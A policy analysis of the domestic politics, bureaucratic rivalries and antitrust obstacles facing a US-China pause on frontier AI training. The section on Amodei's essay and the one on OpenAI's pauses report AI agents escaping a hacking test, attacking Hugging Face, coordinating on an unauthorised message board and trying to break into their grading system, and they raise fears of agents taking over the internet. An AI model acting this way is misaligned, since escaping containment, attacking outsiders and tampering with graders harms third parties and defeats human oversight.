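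Trump nevertheless agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel at that summit. On 29 September he hosted executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, who signed a one-page accord promising internal controls, a safety team, independent audits and a board committee to follow up on problems. He called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no enforceable federal requirement, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*.

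His language had softened by the time he announced "joint guardrails" with Xi on 20 November. After the Shenzhen summit he told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if these would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (quoted in Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). At the summit, however, he had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

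Between the two sets of statements, the Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. A series of technology outages followed, some caused by rushed patches for software flaws that AI had found. Trump then replaced his national cyber director. He may also have wanted a result to announce after a trip that had produced few. These pressures could explain the new tone, but not the dialogue and the incident channel, which he had accepted before any of them. When Trump announced the guardrails, he explained that the technology "may be too super", KJZZ reported. That suggests some worry about safety, though he had also told the UN in September that the United States would be careful.

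On the simplest reading, Trump changed his position less than the headlines suggested. He objects to a global body with authority over American companies, and a private understanding between two presidents doesn't create one. His objection therefore doesn't rule out a bilateral pause, but his condition about market value probably does in practice. In November, a scandal at Nvidia wiped nearly $1 trillion from the value of large technology companies in one day, and investors would have more reason to sell if a government halted the training of new models.

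### Bessent, Lutnick and the chip rules

Even if a leader sincerely changes their mind, government departments still have to carry out the new policy. The administration's dispute over chip exports shows how much discretion those departments have.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips, and Chinese firms used its computing power remotely. For months the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative wanted to add the company to an export control list, but the Commerce Department, which runs the list, didn't add it. "Commerce has the pen," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained on television on 13 November, according to Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Export rules have long let an interagency committee add a company by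 majority vote, but Commerce chairs that committee and issues the listing, so it matters less that the other departments outnumber it.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued for selling chips to China so that Chinese firms would keep using American technology. Trump has made the related point that China will build its own chips if it can't buy them. Bessent thinks any leakage of advanced chips helps China catch up.

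Bessent also said that Trump had made it "very clear" that China should get nothing above Nvidia's H100 chip (Schifrin and Taraporevala, *Bessent accuses Lutnick of failing to prevent China from obtaining Nvidia chips*). If so, Commerce was ignoring the president. But a rule published in January 2026 let Commerce approve sales of the more powerful H200 to China case by case. By 11 May it had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). A week after his complaint, Bessent himself said that China could buy H200s under licence. On 16 November Trump told reporters that there were two views about offending China and that neither was wrong. Lutnick could fairly reply that Trump had given him no clear order.

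The delay ended when it became embarrassing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in mid-November over an affair with a Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence suspects of spying for China, which China denies. Members of Congress from both parties demanded explanations from Lutnick. Hours before Trump and Bessent left for Asia, Commerce issued a rule requiring overseas data centres that serve customers in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba to identify their end users before they get chips. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) describes the rule as a defeat for Lutnick, whose less restrictive approach Secretary of State Marco Rubio had also opposed.

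A rule can stop working without being repealed, as an earlier chip rule did. The Biden administration had required most foreign companies to get permission before buying advanced chips, starting in May 2025. Two days before the start date, the Commerce Department announced that it wouldn't enforce the requirement. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, told Schifrin that enforcement would have stopped Megaspeed from buying chips without the government's approval. The new administration was dropping its predecessor's policy, so this isn't evidence of a department defying its president.

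An AI pause would also depend on the Commerce Department. It runs export controls, which would supply much of the information about where chips are, and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests the models. A secretary who disliked the pause could slow both the collection of that information and the testing, and "joint guardrails" is too vague an instruction to prevent that.

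### Who would speak for Washington?

Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals, meaning that the officials who know how to test frontier models are not the ones with the power to restrict them. In Washington, this has produced a contest over who leads.

Bessent runs the AI talks with China because they grew out of the trade negotiations he leads, but he has a small staff and the Treasury has little experience with AI. The Office of the National Cyber Director made what Asia Society calls a "major power play" to become the lead agency, although its work centres on network defence. The National Security Agency will want a say in how and when companies release powerful models. The Energy Department and its nuclear security agency have run classified tests of Anthropic's models since April 2024 to check whether the models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological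 weapon. The State Department's arms control bureau would be the obvious office to handle a treaty.

CAISI has the most experience with the models but the weakest political position. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations while they carried out a new executive order. Chinese negotiators could reasonably wonder whether CAISI's promises would bind anyone.

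Trump tried to impose some order in the autumn by choosing Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence task force. According to Xinhua's *美国国家情报总监出任白宫AI事务主管* (Ou, 2026), its members included Vice President JD Vance, Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff. Clayton has 120 days to report, until about the end of January 2027. By late November Stephen Miller had replaced Wiles, and Sean Cairncross had lost his job as national cyber director. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that Cairncross had clashed with colleagues over how to oversee leading models without burdensome regulation. Such turnover can delay an agreement even when nobody opposes it, because each new official has to learn the subject and may reopen settled questions.

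Two of Trump's technology advisers would be more likely to resist a pause on principle. David Sacks stepped down as the White House's AI chief in March but now co-chairs the president's science and technology council. He argued in September that China had already rejected a slowdown and that nobody could check its promises. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes him as saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify". His claim about China goes further than Beijing's public statements. When a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about slowing frontier development, its spokesman criticised "threat narratives" but took no position on any particular way of pacing it, according to Poe Zhao in The Indian Express.

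Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has mostly worked on promoting AI. In July he told a House committee that the country could not take its "technological dominance" for granted (*US pushes AI science race against China* (2026)). He could influence a pause, though he hasn't campaigned against one as Sacks has. Trump's order of 29 September gave Kratsios, as presidential science adviser, 60 days to propose a legal definition of super intelligence. If Congress restricted "super intelligence" and used that definition, his wording would help determine which models the law covered.

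At the Pentagon, Hegseth plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, so he has reason to prefer the narrower version of the Trump-Xi understanding, in which only a "major military operation" requires human involvement. Frudd reports that Senator Mark Kelly has introduced two bills to protect human judgment in military AI, neither of which Congress has passed. The armed forces would probably also ask for an exemption from a training cap, or for something in return for supporting it, as the Joint Chiefs did over the limited test ban in 1963. A broad military exemption might satisfy them, but China might then withdraw its support.

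### The bodies with a stake in Beijing

Xi has repeatedly called for AI to stay under human control, so he doesn't seem to be ruling out an agreement in principle. Below him, many party, state and military bodies share responsibility for AI. The last column of the table is inferred from their duties, as described by Asia Society, because outsiders have no record of what these bodies think of a pause.

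| Body | Its part in AI policy | What it might resist |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | Represents China in international talks | Little, since an agreement would raise its standing |
| Cyberspace Administration | Regulates algorithms and online content, and registers generative AI services | A new regulator with overlapping powers |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Plans investment and computing infrastructure | Limits on new data centres |
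| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Sets industrial policy and technical standards | Limits on what Chinese companies may build |
| Ministries of public security and state security | Police networks and gather intelligence | Foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres |
| People's Liberation Army | Tracks commercial breakthroughs and passes them to military users | Limits or inspections that cover military computing |

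None of these bodies both specialises in testing frontier models and has authority over everything the others handle. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which foreigners sometimes treat as CAISI's counterpart, is a network of institutions, some of which evaluate models, but the association itself doesn't. If an agreement required each government to certify that a model was safe before a pause could end, Beijing would have to create or choose an office to do it, and several ministries would want the job.

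Foreign negotiators also deal with the less powerful parts of the Chinese government. The foreign ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the planning commission or the army. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who negotiates with Bessent, has more influence, but he is responsible for finance and trade. Asia Society thinks Xi has divided the AI portfolio among senior leaders, leaving the system "fragmented by design". Xi might therefore have to settle a dispute between the planners and the generals himself.

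Since 2018, the Chinese army has had its own local teams, under the Central Military Commission, watching for useful commercial technology in cities such as Shenzhen and Xi'an. They seem to have kept working through recent purges of senior officers. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an adversary does. Requiring a human to approve each decision would reduce that speed.

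Orders from the top don't always get results in China either. The government created a National Data Administration in 2023 to build a national data market, and its early attempts to list the data that companies hold reportedly met resistance. An inventory of advanced chips would require companies to reveal information at least as valuable. Asia Society's evidence here is mostly organisation charts, officials' career histories and press reports, which show who could obstruct an agreement but not who has tried to.

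### China's debate over the nuclear test ban

The best-documented precedent is China's decision to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. Gill and Medeiros (2000), in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, call it the first time China agreed in a multilateral treaty to cap its own weapons capabilities under verifiable conditions. They describe a "fractious internal debate" and "deep reservations" among the military and its scientists. China had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000, so a ban would preserve a large American advantage in weapons design. Chinese AI developers, who trail the leading American laboratories, could similarly object that a cap on training would preserve the American lead.

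Foreign pressure helped the treaty's supporters. Russia, Britain and the United States had stopped testing, and after France finished its last series in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Japan had suspended grant aid after a Chinese test in May 1995. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan protested about pollution from the test site near their borders. Developing countries, whose good opinion Beijing valued, overwhelmingly wanted a ban. Gill and Medeiros conclude that the leadership signed mainly for China's image and some possible long-term security benefits.

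The weapons scientists still had time to finish work they could not do later, because China kept testing until July 1996, two months before it signed. The timing is consistent with a bargain between them and the leadership but doesn't prove there was one. Beijing also worried that other countries would abuse on-site inspections, according to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*. It pressed for more than a simple majority to approve them, and the final treaty requires 30 votes on a council of 51. Inspections would be open to similar objections in AI talks.

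A negotiator abroad may know little about the argument at home. In 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. Sha Zukang, the de facto head of China's delegation, had worked with the Americans for indefinite extension and assumed that Beijing agreed. He recalled in *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (Heilmann, 2016) that the opposing view won in Beijing towards the end of the preparations, and that he did not know because he was serving abroad as an ambassador. He then got the decision reversed, partly by pointing out that many developing countries had already sponsored indefinite extension.

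This account comes from Sha alone, 21 years later, and he takes much of the credit for the success it describes. It also concerns a treaty that let China keep its weapons, so the army had less to lose from it than from the test ban. But Sha had little reason to invent his surprise at his own government. In the same way, Bessent could reach a sincere understanding with He Lifeng and later find that the security ministries had never accepted it.

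One important difference between these cases and AI is how much expertise China's foreign ministry has. In the late 1990s *Chinese Reactions to the Indian and Pakistani Tests* ranked the ministry first among the institutions that mattered for arms control policy, ahead of the army. The ministry set up an arms control department in 1997 and built up its own experts. On frontier AI it relies heavily on outside academics, so it would be in a weaker position to argue with the army's engineers.

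### Does an authoritarian government have a ratification problem?

The nuclear test ban suggests that an AI agreement would need some domestic consent in China as well as in the United States, although people who write about such agreements sometimes assume that Xi can order whatever he likes. They are partly right, since Jiang Zemin's government signed the test ban over the objections of its military scientists, and no Chinese legislator could obstruct the treaty as Jesse Helms did in Washington. But the leadership needed more than two years of negotiation and a good deal of foreign pressure before it signed, and it was still looking after the objectors' concerns at the end.

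Xi's control over the army looks firmer than Jiang's was, since he has removed many of its senior commanders. That makes 1996 a doubtful guide to how much open resistance he would face. Implementation could still fail, because officers who are afraid to object might formally accept a limit and then hide a computing cluster from their own leaders as well as from inspectors. Outsiders have no good evidence about how likely that is, and American intelligence agencies would find it hard to tell such a cluster from one that Xi had approved.

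China still hasn't ratified the test ban treaty. In *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2010), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs promised that the government would "continue to promote the ratification". That wording would fit a government with domestic opponents to persuade just as well as one waiting for the United States to ratify first, and the public record doesn't settle which it was. China has announced no nuclear test since July 1996, although American officials have accused it of conducting small ones in secret.

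## Opposition from firms and inside them

If the United States and China agreed to a pause, companies would still have to stop the training runs. A company can lobby officials and legislators to reject or soften the agreement. It can also fail to keep a commitment because its own managers, directors, investors, staff or lawyers won't accept it.

A chief executive can sincerely ask the government to limit AI development while the company's lawyers advise that arranging a limit with rivals would be illegal. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development, and six days later some of their customers sued them, alleging that they had agreed with one another to slow down.

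### Why a few companies can outweigh many voters

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. In a large group, each member can leave the work to somebody else.

Suppose that a six-month pause would cost one company $10 billion in profit, and that the reduction in danger would be worth $200 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $60 billion, six times what the company would lose. But the company would break even on a $100 million campaign that lowered the chance of a pause by one percentage point. The same change would cost each member of the public $2, which is too little for most people to spend an afternoon calling senators.

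Olson's argument applies best to decisions that few people follow, such as how an agency defines a training run, and less well to issues already in the news. The Senate, for example, dropped the moratorium that companies had wanted on state AI laws. Industries also sometimes support limits, which can be tolerable or even profitable when they bind competitors too. American chemical manufacturers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, and DuPont came to support restrictions on the ozone-destroying chemicals it sold.

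### What different companies would lose

AI companies don't form a single lobby, because a pause would affect their businesses in different ways.

| Type of company | What it would lose | What might make a pause tolerable |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers, such as Nvidia and AMD | Orders for new training clusters, and some foreign sales if the agreement controlled chips | Continued demand for chips that run existing models |
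| Cloud providers, such as Microsoft and Amazon | Rent from training, and some customers' privacy | Freedom to keep renting out computing power for other work |
| Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic | The next model, while they still paid for staff and chips | The same limit on every rival |
| Open-weight developers, such as DeepSeek | Freedom to publish models that anyone can download and modify | An exemption for models below a certain size |

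Some cloud providers also invest in AI developers, so they might oppose a pause to protect their shares even if their data centres stayed full. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. Open-weight developers would have more to fear than other firms from an agreement that required companies to withdraw a model found to be dangerous, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

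In September, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that companies should hold back unsafe products until they knew how to control them, according to a Reuters post in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). This position suited a chip maker because it leaves the decision to each of Nvidia's customers and doesn't limit how many chips they buy.

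Companies and their investors also spend money on elections. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the founding backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It wants one national set of AI rules instead of separate state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards. NDTV Profit put the money in the midterm fight over AI at $110 million.

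Critics accuse both camps of spending money to get rules that suit them. David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, accused Anthropic of frightening people to capture its regulators. Safety campaigners see Leading the Future as an attempt to remove state laws before Congress has passed anything to replace them. Neither Anthropic nor Leading the Future's main backers want AI development to stop, so a senator who favoured a full pause could not rely on either side's money.

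### Amodei's plan to slow down

Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026 for two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, which he thought could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was OpenAI's loss of control of its agents in July. About 1,200 agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to break into the system that was grading them.

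Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order.

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could report incidents and check whether the company kept its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
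2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Holland & Knight describe possible checkpoints, at which a model that could, for example, attack software on its own would have to pass safety tests before its developer continued. Companies might also limit computing power, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.
3. The United States and other democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, if they could find a way to verify it.

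Amodei was asking companies to slow down, not to halt training. His follow-up essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), described stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He also supported keeping export controls on chips for China. He therefore agreed with supporters of the MIRI draft's halt about inspections but opposed them on the main question of whether to halt.

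Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Dario Amodei within hours, but none of them accepted the whole plan. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace development and promised to admit independent evaluators. Musk replied only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that this committed him to no particular policy. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who was not among the three, signed Trump's September accord and called it a starting point for industry-wide standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord sets no limit on the pace of development.

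*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, describes several interpretations of the essay, including that of readers who dismissed it as marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Amodei could have had a commercial motive and still believed what he wrote. The evaluators are a better test of his sincerity than the essay's tone, because Anthropic gives up some secrecy by admitting them, and other people can see whether they arrive. By November Anthropic had begun working with them.

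Amodei had promised that pacing would preserve the American lead, which answered one of the Senate's main objections. The plan was harder to sell in Beijing, where state media cited that ambition as proof that the plan was meant to hold China back. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, China Daily compared the plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

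### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons. Agreements between competitors to restrict output usually fall into this group, and a pause could too, because it is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

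The legal risk depends on how companies design the pause. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, examined a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a company stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other companies stop work on similar models until the problem is fixed. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little risk. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a joint agreement, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's product. A formal promise to stop together carries the most risk, because the notices, checks and penalties that would make it credible would also give a plaintiff written proof that the companies had agreed.

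The Supreme Court refused to make a safety exception to antitrust law in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court replied that the Sherman Act doesn't let an industry decide that competition itself is dangerous. Felstead allows that judges might treat AI differently because its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who aren't customers, but no company can be sure of that before it signs an agreement.

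A better defence is the doctrine of ancillary restraints. A restriction that would be illegal by itself can be lawful if it is reasonably necessary for a legitimate joint project. For example, partners in a business can usually promise not to compete with that business, because few people would form partnerships otherwise.

Suppose two laboratories opened a joint testing centre, and each promised not to release a new model until the centre had examined it, which could take up to 30 days. The delay would serve the testing and end with it, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason. The laboratories could argue that testing gives customers better products and more reason to trust them, which benefits competition as well as safety. If they instead promised not to train a larger model for six months, the restriction would be the whole purpose of the agreement. They could describe safety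 research as the joint project, but a judge would ask why each laboratory couldn't do that research while continuing to compete.

*NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) helps the companies somewhat. Felstead quotes the case for the general rule that courts condemn limits on output, but the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason in that case because sports teams can't produce a league without some common limits. The NCAA still lost, and AI companies would also have to explain why they need common limits when they already make and sell their models separately.

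The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some cooperation between companies. Courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research, and companies that notify the government within 90 days of signing their agreement risk paying only actual damages instead of triple damages. But the Act generally doesn't protect promises to restrict a partner's research outside the joint project, and an agreement to pause would include such a promise.

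### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September. They want to represent paying users across the country. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the subscriptions, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Their lead lawyer warned that AI could kill everyone if profit-driven companies control its safety through private deals.

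ETV Bharat reported that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. American law protects joint requests to the government, so an objection to those would probably have failed. The plaintiffs still have to show that the four companies agreed to slow down and that users got less for their money. Showing that the companies' leaders liked the same essay doesn't prove an agreement. The posts of 12 September are weak evidence for either claim.

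Private messages could be much better evidence. If the case reaches discovery, when each side has to hand over documents, the plaintiffs could ask for records of the companies' conversations. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, has said his company worked with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Those talks may have been legal, but any record of a discussion about release dates would help the plaintiffs.

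The latest reported ruling was procedural and did not decide whether anyone broke the law. SpaceXAI wanted the court to separate the claims against it, and tried to invoke arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, 2026). By 16 November the judge had refused to separate the claims (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 2026). The case was still a proposed class action.

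The suit can discourage cooperation even if it fails. A company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, the chance of triple damages, and state attorneys general who don't have to follow federal policy.

### The request for an exemption

Amodei had asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Read literally, the waiver would let companies discuss a slowdown but not agree on one. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover the slowdown itself.

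Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, was suspicious from the start. He said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted barriers against new competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* found scepticism in both parties. Lina Khan, Ferguson's Democratic predecessor, thought existing law was sufficient, and Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said that legitimate safety work didn't need an exemption. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who has sponsored strict AI bills in the Senate, also refused to support an exemption.

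The companies disagreed about the antitrust waiver. Lehane saw no need for one to talk about safety, and Altman said OpenAI didn't have to wait for one before acting. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under the protection of a waiver. A legislator with doubts can easily cite the disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic as a reason not to act.

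Stanley Woodward, who now heads the antitrust division, was more open to cooperation than Ferguson. He offered to meet any laboratory with a concern, and his department was considering new guidance. One model for that guidance is a 2014 statement in which the two agencies told companies they could share technical information about cyber threats. But that statement covers information such as signs of an attack, not how fast companies should develop their products.

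In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of antitrust experts from across the political spectrum. Most of the experts opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a specific plan. Such a letter would reassure the companies about federal prosecutors. It wouldn't bind private plaintiffs like the four subscribers, although a court might find it persuasive.

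Informal encouragement from the White House would protect the companies even less. The signatories of Trump's accord agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they might assume that his approval makes the meetings legal. Oil companies made a similar argument in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), since officials had known about their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the companies had no statutory approval.

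Trump could offer companies stronger antitrust protection without a new law. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the executive branch sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives those that follow the rules a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. The government would have to show that a slowdown served national defence, and Trump is unlikely to try because he calls the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

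### Would an exemption create a cartel?

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. This suspicion has a sound economic basis. Frontier companies spend heavily on training because a company that falls behind loses customers. If they all stopped at once, each could cut that spending and keep selling its existing model, with less pressure to lower the price. A pause could therefore raise their profits even if AI posed no danger.

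Checking one another's compliance would make the problem worse. The companies would have to exchange information about training plans and release dates, which would also help them avoid competing. If they decided what counted as a safe model, they could choose tests that a newcomer would struggle to pass.

Companies have misused safety rules and joint research in this way before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against approving competing plastic conduit. The proposal failed by four votes, and the Supreme Court later held that the association's role didn't protect the manufacturers from antitrust liability. European competition law would also matter to a pacing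 agreement between democracies. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler to limit the development of cleaner diesel technology.

Supporters of an antitrust exemption could reduce the danger by attaching conditions. Outside evaluators could run the tests and hold the confidential information. The agreement could have an end date, be open to any developer and forbid discussion of prices. Felstead wants a narrow mechanism of this kind and opposes giving AI laboratories general immunity. Even with these conditions, the companies would still choose how much to compete.

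Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a private pacing agreement, but the cartel objection has much less force when a government sets the limit. Felstead points out that if Congress required every developer to stop at a certain capability, obeying the law would not be a conspiracy. The same would be true of a treaty that Congress had implemented. Companies that ask for an antitrust exemption can fairly reply that a new law might take years, but that is a reason to make any exemption expire once Congress acts.

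### What companies ask Congress for

Companies can support regulation and still try to limit what it would let a government do. OpenAI proposed a governance framework in the spring of 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the framework described preemption, which replaces state laws with a federal one, in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors that the system would need. If Congress passed the detailed parts first, it would remove existing state rules before the federal ones worked.

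Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic proposed government testing modelled on aviation safety, which Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). They also criticised a clause that would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

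Requiring proof of imminent danger would make the bill a poor basis for carrying out a pause agreement, because a pause is most useful before anyone can show that a particular model will cause a catastrophe. Under the leaked text, the government could promise China that American companies would stop, then lose in court because it couldn't prove that the danger was imminent. Anthropic had a respectable reason for involving the courts, since they offer companies some protection against an agency that blocks models for political reasons. But requiring the government to show that a company had exceeded an agreed limit would give similar protection and be much easier to apply.

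Amodei's November essay went further than the leaked bill. He called for laws that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and slow the pace at the frontier. He also opposed broad preemption. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argued that Amodei has to believe careful management can make AI safe, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of racing to build it. Mowshowitz considers even the best practices that Anthropic hopes to spread "woefully inadequate".

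### OpenAI's temporary pauses

Companies can also pause development without asking anybody. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and stopped work on its next model, Astra. According to a headline carried by Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), its agents escaped from a test environment again in September. OpenAI paused a second time, halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

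These pauses show that a frontier developer can briefly halt its most valuable work and survive commercially. They also raised little antitrust risk, because OpenAI acted alone. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI would accept a long pause. It released Astra on 3 September, so the first interruption can't have delayed that release by more than about two months. No rival had to stop, and OpenAI chose when to restart. It was also responding to failures of its own systems, which it would have wanted to fix anyway.

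### Staff who want a pause and staff who might resist one

Pressure to slow down has come from employees as well as executives. In July 2026 senior staff at several leading laboratories signed a statement saying that competition was too intense for any company to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for pacing development. The AI Daily Brief noted that the staff had signed as individuals, not on behalf of their companies. The subscribers' lawyers nevertheless cite the statement as evidence of an early conspiracy. Asking the government for help is lawful, but the accusation could make other employees more careful about what they sign.

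Some employees want to go further. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A public statement in October 2025 had called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed it could be done safely and the public supported it. At least one OpenAI researcher signed it. In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought they could fix the problem, and others wanted training to stop. News reports can't show how common each view is, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist.

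Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would satisfy an agreement that restricted only the release of models, but the company could still use a dangerous model to build its successor. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Employees who understand this gap could help negotiators draft a pause that covers training as well as release.

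Researchers are hard to replace, so managers have to take their objections seriously. In 2018, after thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, the company decided not to renew it. Staff could also tell inspectors about a hidden training run if the law protected them from dismissal or prosecution.

But employees could use the same power to defeat a pause. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within a week. Although the dispute was not about a pause, it showed how quickly staff can overrule a board. Many employees also own shares, and some have spent their careers trying to build the systems that a pause would delay. If only American companies stopped, the most impatient researchers could take their knowledge to a developer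 abroad.

### What directors owe investors

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 at $83 each, in the largest stock market listing on record. The Associated Press reported that the first day's trading valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. Much of that value depends on models that Anthropic hasn't built yet, so shareholders who paid for future growth have a reason to resist a pause.

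Directors have some legal freedom to support a pause that shareholders oppose. Courts in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, rarely overrule a business decision that informed directors made in good faith and without a personal conflict of interest. A board could argue that a pause would help avoid an accident that would ruin the company. Directors can also face lawsuits for ignoring a central safety risk. In 2019, Delaware's Supreme Court let such a case proceed against the directors of an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people.

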